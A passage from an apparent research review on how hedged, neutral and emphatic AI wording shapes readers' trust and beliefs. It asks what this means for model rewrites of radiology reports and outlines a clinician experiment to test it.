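The remaining changes matter only if readers respond to them. Experiments suggest that readers do, but these experiments mostly concern a model's own answers, not its rewrites of an expert's text.

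In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were difficult, so most people had to judge by the explanation. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

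People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, would have been higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore did not convey much of the doubt that was detectable inside the models.

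In a second experiment, the team varied the stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). People trusted the answers more with each increase in stated confidence. They also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Patient versions of radiology reports are often longer than the originals. If length affects patients as it affected the participants in this experiment, a plain-language report could make a diagnosis more convincing even when it keeps every hedge. This is only a possibility, because none of the participants read a medical report.

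The team then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by analyzing only the responses in which the two agreed. People's trust became better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They usually chose the model's answer, and when they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time. Readers can take a hedge as a warning and still lack the knowledge to find a better answer.

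Hedges did improve decisions in an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), where 404 people answered medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Deleting such hedges would presumably remove this benefit. However, a radiologist's hedges are usually less personal and express doubt about a patient's condition, so readers may respond to them differently.

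#### Plain statements and emphatic ones

It would be natural to assume that the more confident a text sounds, the more it persuades. The results of Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, are more complicated. They asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, show how strongly they believed or agreed with each one, read an AI's response and then rate the claim again. The responses were hedged ("might", "I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). The researchers measured the change in belief as

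shift = *a*(*x*₂ − *x*₁),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the ratings before and after reading, and *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. A person who moved from 40 to 60 after reading a supportive response would have a shift of 20.

| Wording of the AI's response | Average shift toward the AI's position | Ratings that moved away from the AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
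| Neutral | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

The last figure in the table comes from the paper's counts. Its text gives 45.1%, which those counts contradict.

Neutral responses shifted people's opinions the most, and only neutral responses made people significantly more likely to change sides than hedged responses did. This is a concern for rewriting because changing "may be" to "is" turns a hedged statement into a neutral one without adding emphasis that might make readers wary. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that people relied on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones.

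The average difference between hedged and neutral responses was only five points. But people with weaker initial beliefs moved further, and many patients have no firm opinion about an unfamiliar finding before reading the report. However, some of the hedges were blunt disclaimers such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and removing one probably changes a message more than replacing "may represent" with "represents".

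Belem and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that more confident outputs change beliefs more. The experiment supports this for the change from hedged to neutral wording, but not from neutral to emphatic. They also cite *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a conceptual argument that describes how people may use AI to form, maintain or revise their beliefs, and how those beliefs can come to feel like their own. If so, a patient might remember "I have pneumonia" after forgetting that it came from a model's summary. The idea is plausible, but it is not evidence about how much a missing hedge changes what people believe.

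#### What overconfidence does to later hedges

Readers may also learn to distrust a source that has misled them. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which people answered 50 difficult trivia questions with help from an AI agent called Marvin. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. They received feedback after every question. Each version of the game had 25 players.

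When Marvin sounded sure only of its right answers, players made the best choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 questions and was well calibrated afterward. Players made the best choice 76% of the time in the first part and 86% in the second, so they recovered only partly. In the underconfident version, Marvin hedged five right answers in the first part, and players recovered fully, making the best choice 66% of the time in the first part and 98% in the second.

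Players of the overconfident version also began to misread the hedges that were still accurate. They relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the control condition, even though every hedged answer was wrong. A rewriting tool that sometimes removes hedges could make readers worse at interpreting the ones it keeps. Doctors might notice such errors when test results come back, but patients often get no comparable feedback. However, the groups were small, and losing a point in a trivia game is a poor proxy for making a medical mistake.

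### From changed wording to a clinical decision

These experiments measure trust, beliefs and choices in artificial tasks. None of them tests whether a model's rewrite of a radiologist's hedge changes a doctor's decision about a patient. The two 2026 rewriting studies do not test this either, although Du and colleagues plan experiments on whether altered certainty changes clinicians' decisions. The earlier appendicitis calculation shows how many reports would be wrong, but not how many of those patients would have surgery.

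To test the effect on readers directly, researchers could give clinicians short case histories containing either the original impression or a model's rewrite. The clinicians would estimate the probability of disease and choose the next step, such as treatment, another scan or discharge. No clinician would see both versions of the same case. If each saw only one case, the study would need about 385 clinicians per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who chose treatment. Giving each clinician several cases would reduce that number.

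The histories should include symptoms and laboratory results, because doctors rarely decide from the report alone. A patient with a high fever and a productive cough may get antibiotics with either "may represent pneumonia" or "consistent with pneumonia" in the report. A changed hedge is most likely to alter the decision when the other evidence leaves the doctor unsure whether to treat, so the study should include many such cases.
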